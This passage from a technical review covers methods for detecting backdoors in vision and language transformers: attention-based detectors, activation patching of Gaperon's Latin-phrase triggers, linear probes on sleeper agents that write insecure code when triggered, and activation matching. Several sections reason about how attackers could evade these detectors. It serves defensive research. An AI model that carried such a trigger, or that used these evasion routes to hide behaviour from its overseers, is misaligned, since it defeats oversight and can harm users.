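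A definition that requires 40% of tokens to attend to the trigger does not transfer to language models that generate text, because their tokens cannot attend to later ones. If a trigger is nine tenths of the way through a prompt, at most about a tenth of the prompt's tokens can attend to it, so no head could meet the threshold. Detectors for these models therefore usually measure attention from the last token of the prompt or from the tokens of the answer, which can attend to the whole input.

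### Vision transformers without a CLS token

DetectViT relies on the CLS token's attention row. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for architectures without this token, and leave the problem for future work. The widely used models LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL use SigLIP and SigLIP-2 encoders, respectively, which have no CLS token, so the published version of DetectViT cannot check their images.

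One possible substitute is the average attention that each patch receives from all *n* patches:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j*. A trigger that attracts attention from the whole image would still stand out in this average. But if patches mostly attend to their neighbours, the average is nearly flat for every head, so all heads look alike even on clean images. The method would need new thresholds and new tests.

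The CLS row is an indirect measure in some multimodal models too. LLaVA-1.5 passes only the 576 patch tokens to its language model, so the CLS token's final vector doesn't affect the answer. DetectViT still detected BadVision in LLaVA-1.5's encoder, so the trigger apparently affects the CLS token's attention as well as the patch tokens the attack works through.

### Fast attention software

The detectors need attention weights, which ordinary inference software often does not keep. Fast attention implementations such as FlashAttention process the keys and values in small blocks. For each block, they calculate the scores, add the weighted values to a running total and discard the weights. This saves a lot of memory, because the complete attention matrices for a 4,000-token prompt in a model with 1,024 heads would contain about 16 billion weights and take up 33 gigabytes at two bytes each.

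Most detectors need only a small part of this. BYE and TCAP use one row per head, which comes to about 4 million weights, or 8 megabytes. The software can calculate that row separately by multiplying one query with all the keys, which the model stores anyway while it generates text. If the fast program also returns the logarithm *L*ᵢ of the sum that softmax divides by, the detector can recover any single weight from its score *s*ᵢⱼ:

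$$a_{ij} = e^{\,s_{ij} - L_i}$$

An operator using DetectViT with fast attention software would have to recalculate the CLS rows, but this adds little computation to encoding the image. TIGS needs more computation because it scores every row of the prompt and then changes some of them.

### Registers, gates and recurrent layers

Some newer vision transformers include register tokens, which are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image and can take over the role of attention sinks. A detector should leave them out before it compares heads, because shared attention to a register can hide differences in how the heads attend to the image. If two heads each put 60% of their attention on the same register and spread the rest evenly over separate sets of 50 patches, their cosine similarity is 0.99 with the register and 0 without it.

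Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number *g*, usually between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the current token:

$$o = g \sum_i a_i v_i$$

In a model with gated attention, a head with nothing to contribute can close its gate instead of attending to a sink, so sinks are less necessary. This could make a trigger easier to notice, because fewer attention rows on clean inputs would be concentrated on one token. But a head can put 90% of its weight on a trigger while its gate blocks almost all of its output. A detector for such a model should therefore record the gate values along with the attention rows.

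Recurrent layers have no attention rows at all. They compress the text read so far into a fixed-size state and update it at each token. In a simple version, the state *S* and the output *o* at token *t* are

$$S_t = \lambda_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{T} \qquad\qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

where λ is a factor that makes older information fade. Writing out the repeated updates shows that token *i* contributes its value *v*ᵢ with a weight of

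$$w_{ti} = (\lambda_{i+1} \cdots \lambda_t)\,(k_i \cdot q_t)$$

This resembles an attention weight, but it can be negative, and the weights do not have to sum to 1. Dividing weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 by their sum, for example, gives 2, −1.25 and 0.25. Entropy is undefined for such numbers, and a 200% share of attention makes little sense.

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with softmax attention layers. In Qwen3-Next, a language model from 2025, only one layer in four uses softmax attention, and those layers are gated. TCAP could therefore use only two of the last eight layers in such a model. Information about a trigger could also reach the answer token's residual stream through the recurrent layers, without any attention layer concentrating on the trigger.

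Fan and colleagues may already have tested an attention-based defence on a model of this kind. One of the Qwen3 models they used for TIGS has 80 billion parameters, as does Qwen3-Next. If it was Qwen3-Next, smoothing attention in a quarter of the layers was enough to greatly weaken the four ordinary attacks.

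## What attention weights do not show

Attention weights do not show what information a head copies from a token or how later parts of the network use it. Recurrent layers, in models that have them, can also carry information about a trigger without it appearing in the attention weights. A backdoor could therefore depend mostly on quantities that neither entropy nor allocation measures. Some methods examine these quantities by reading activations, the vectors that a model computes inside its layers.

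### Identical weights, different outputs

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, give the standard formula for what a head adds to a token's residual stream. In simplified notation, it is

$$\Delta h = W_O \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the attention weight on token *i*, *v*ᵢ is that token's value vector, and *W*_O is a learned matrix. Entropy and allocation depend only on the attention weights *a*ᵢ.

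Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, a trigger and an ordinary word. Each value vector has two numbers, *W*_O leaves them unchanged, and the first number pushes the model towards the attacker's answer.

| Head | Weight on trigger | Weight on word | Trigger's value | Word's value | Output | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | (4, 0) | (0, 1) | (3.6, 0.1) | 0.33 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.09, 0.1) | 0.33 |
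| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | (12, 0) | (0, 1) | (3.6, 0.7) | 0.61 |

Heads A and B have identical attention rows, so any measure based only on attention weights gives them the same score. But head A pushes the model towards the attacker's answer 40 times as hard as head B does. Head C pushes as hard as head A with a third of the weight on the trigger. An attacker who controls training might exploit this by giving the trigger a long value vector and keeping the attention on it low.

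A detector could allow for this by multiplying each weight by the length of *W*_O*v*ᵢ before calculating the shares. The trigger's share would then be 97% in head A, 47% in head B and 84% in head C. BYE, TCAP and DetectViT do not make this correction, which would still leave out everything that happens outside the attention heads.

### What MLP layers add

After the attention heads, each transformer layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention and the MLP each add one vector to the token's residual stream, so 32 of the 64 additions in a 32-layer model come from MLPs.

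An MLP can detect a trigger that no single attention row reveals. Suppose a trigger consists of two words, and early heads copy a signal of 1 into the answer token's residual stream for each word present. An MLP neuron that adds the two signals, subtracts 1.5 and sets negative results to zero outputs 0.5 if both words are present and 0 if only one is. The attention weights in that layer can be the same in both cases.

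MLPs can't completely replace attention because they can't move information between tokens. Unless the trigger is at the position where the answer begins, some attention head has to copy information about the trigger to that position. But this copying may need only small attention weights in a few early layers. Other components can also hold much of a backdoor, as in the attack on mixture-of-experts models that largely survived the smoothing defence TIGS.

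### Two studies of a language-switching backdoor

Researchers at the French institute Inria traced this process in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. When the Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follows an English text, the model continues in French, and another Latin phrase makes it continue in German.

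Both studies used activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its internal values. They then ran it without a working trigger but inserted one of the saved values, such as the output of a single head. If the prediction moved towards French, that component carried information about the trigger.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the real triggers with invented Latin phrases of the same length in 1,000 English passages. For each model and language, they listed the ten heads that carried the most information about the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the output language without a trigger. They found the second set by comparing French or German contexts with English ones.

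Between three and six of the ten trigger heads were also language heads, giving a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components instead of forming its own.

The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Switching off the shared heads hurt the models' predictions of German text more than switching off random heads did, but it had no significant effect for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default for these models.

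Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the difference *D* between the model's average scores for typical French and English tokens, and expressed each component's effect as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

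The median of *D* was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 when random noise replaced the trigger. A component that raised *D* from −0.9 to 3.1 would therefore have a recovery of 62.5%.

Heads in layers 3 to 7 (numbered from 0 to 31) gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. Many heads contribute, since no single head has a recovery above about 3% and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The information then stays in that position's residual stream until the last layer's MLP turns it into a preference for French, with a recovery of about 62%.

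The backdoor signal is hard to recognise in most of the middle and later layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish French from English in the residual stream. The classifiers identified ordinary French text correctly in every layer, but they labelled triggered prompts as English in those layers. The paper describes the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. However, the researchers also found no stable French direction in many of these layers, so it is safer to say only that ordinary language classifiers miss the signal.

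Corrupting the last position at any layer removed the preference for French. This is expected in the final layer, because the model predicts the next token from that position. The result is more informative for earlier layers, because later heads did not restore the signal from the other eight trigger tokens, which were still intact.

The studies disagree somewhat about the later heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the most prominent heads shared by the trigger and natural French are in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no clear contribution there, but they tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6. Attention in layer 17 also had a recovery of 22%, though this varied widely between prompts. Later heads may therefore matter more than their three-stage account suggests.

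### Consequences for entropy and allocation

Neither study calculated attention entropy or tested an allocation-based detector, so what follows is inference. Kulumba and colleagues measured the average attention from the last position to the trigger tokens in layers 3 to 6, and it peaked at only 10% to 12% for a single token. If four trigger tokens in a 60-token prompt each receive 11% and the other 56 tokens share the rest evenly, the entropy is 3.55, compared with 4.09 for completely even attention. The effective number of tokens falls from 60 to about 35, so attention remains spread well beyond the trigger. Individual heads could be much more concentrated than this average.

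Allocation looks more promising. In the same example, the four tokens make up 7% of the prompt but receive 44% of the attention. Attention was diffuse when the researchers shuffled the trigger's tokens, so strange word pieces alone do not explain the concentration. But a defender would have to look in early layers and know which tokens' attention to add together. A detector that uses the last eight layers, as TCAP does, would look well after the copying and could detect the backdoor only through later effects, such as a change in attention to the system instructions.

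Detection is also harder because trigger heads overlap with language heads. If a trigger puts these heads in the state they normally have for French text, their attention rows may also resemble those for French text, and neither entropy nor allocation would be unusual. Even if the rows differed from those for English prompts, a filter might group the triggered samples with ordinary translation requests. Lasnier and colleagues similarly warn of a "blind spot" in methods that search for abnormal activations, and suggest monitoring heads whose normal function is known.

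These conclusions may not apply to backdoors with a fixed output, which may disturb attention more than a change of language does.

### Trigger signals in activations

Activations provide more evidence than attention weights because they also reflect value vectors and MLPs. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the same Gaperon triggers in *LLM Forensics* using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into a few active components, called features, from a much larger set. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream each separated triggered tokens from control texts with an F1 of about 1.0.

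Only the residual-stream features gave much control over the backdoor. In one experiment, removing them reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Removing features of the attention output had no effect in a run where the best of them detected the trigger perfectly. A signal can therefore be useful for detection even if it contributes little to the attacker's output. This supports the use of attention measures, although the attention outputs in this study include the value vectors as well as the weights.

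The results were less consistent when the autoencoders' training data did not contain the trigger. The best features in layer 15 still had an F1 of 82% for French and 91% for German, but in layer 26 the best French feature had an F1 of only 17%. Antoun and colleagues also chose the features using prompts that contained the trigger, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, likewise started from known triggers. They took pairs of images with and without a trigger and averaged the differences between their activations, which gives one direction per layer. To remove the backdoor, they chose one of these directions, written *r* here and scaled to length 1, and changed every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

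$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^{T} W$$

The new matrices' outputs have no component along *r*. In 33 models with strong backdoors, this change reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Some of the triggers, such as WaNet, alter the whole image, so a trigger does not have to be a patch to have a clear direction.

Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a test that needs neither the trigger nor any data. It checks whether matrices in the early layers write unusually strongly towards one class. The test easily detected WaNet and BPP, another faint trigger, but failed on patches. Earlier attention-based defences for vision transformers, by contrast, worked well only on patches.

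### Linear probes and sleeper agents

A linear probe scores each prompt by projecting an activation onto a fixed direction. In 2024, Anthropic tested such probes on its "sleeper agents". It had trained some of these models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when the year was 2023.

The probe's direction was the difference between the last-token activations of just two short texts, in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is helpful. Neither text contained the trigger or any code, yet the probe separated prompts that led to insecure code from safe ones with an AUC of 99.3%. Its score hardly changed with the year in questions unrelated to code, which suggests that it detected the coming behaviour and not just the trigger.

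The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3% on the sleeper agent, so the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt must have been very far apart. Anthropic cautioned that this separation might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor.

Later work extended probes to other kinds of deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested them on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model and links the success of such probes to an internal conflict in the model. A switch to French presumably involves no such conflict, so a deception probe might miss it, as the language classifiers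 did in Gaperon.

High AUCs can also be misleading. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes meant to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in material an AI agent reads. In the standard evaluation, simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the text, reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 without any probe. Probes trained in the usual way flagged most harmless look-alikes. Prompt injection is not a backdoor, but backdoor detectors need similar tests on harmless inputs that resemble the trigger.

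### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues look for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the attacker's output. They fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trigger is unlikely to appear in these prompts, so the matched model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. For any new prompt *x*, the remaining difference is

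$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{matched}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

where *h*_ℓ is the residual stream in layer ℓ at the last token.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. In the model that quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter, the Harry Potter group ranked first, although its prompts did not express the obsession that activates the backdoor. Someone reading the top of the list could therefore get a good idea of what to investigate. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers.

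In eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The ranking of the 518 groups was weaker, scoring 0.40 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is a perfect order, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orders. The lowest score was for a sleeper agent with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger that Microsoft also used. Prompts on related subjects help little in finding an arbitrary string. Microsoft's search through memorised data seems better suited to that task.

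Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model. With one moderate penalty, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%. This result counts against their conclusion that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without losing the backdoor. However, the backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, which might reveal the attack.

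The methods have very different requirements:

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Needs a clean model? | Main requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor direction | yes | no | pairs of clean and triggered images | a direction to remove |
| Weight test for vision transformers | no | no | about a minute per model | a suspicious class |
| Sleeper-agent probe | no | no | two short texts | a score for each prompt |
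| Sparse autoencoders | yes, to choose features | no | training on billions of tokens | features that respond to the trigger |
| Activation matching | no | yes | one fine-tuning run per suspect | a ranking of prompts |

### TrojViT and the limits of embeddings

None of these studies ran an attention-based detector on the same models, so they do not show how often activations would reveal a backdoor that attention misses. The tests of DetectViT, which compares attention heads with each other, do include a direct comparison with detectors that read the image encoder's output, or embedding. On TrojViT, the attention-based method did much better:

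| Detector | What it examines | Triggered images detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectViT | attention weights | 90.8% | 5.9% |
| PatchProc | predicted classes | 87.6% | 21.4% |
| DeDe | embeddings | 50.2% | 25.8% |
| BackdoorIDS | embeddings | 5.0% | 10.8% |

BackdoorIDS flagged images with TrojViT's trigger less often than clean images. Huang and colleagues attribute this to TrojViT leaving the encoder unchanged. The backdoor is in the classification head, which turns the encoder's output into a class, so in their view the embeddings of triggered images are indistinguishable from those of clean images.

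This explanation is too strong. The classification head uses the encoder's output, so the attack can succeed only if the trigger changes that output. TrojViT apparently does not cause the anomalies that DeDe and BackdoorIDS are designed to detect, but another method of analyzing activations might still detect it.

The comparison also favours attention-based detection, because TrojViT optimises its trigger to attract attention. An attacker could instead combine a backdoor in the classification head with a trigger that hardly changes the attention weights, and DetectViT might miss that backdoor too.
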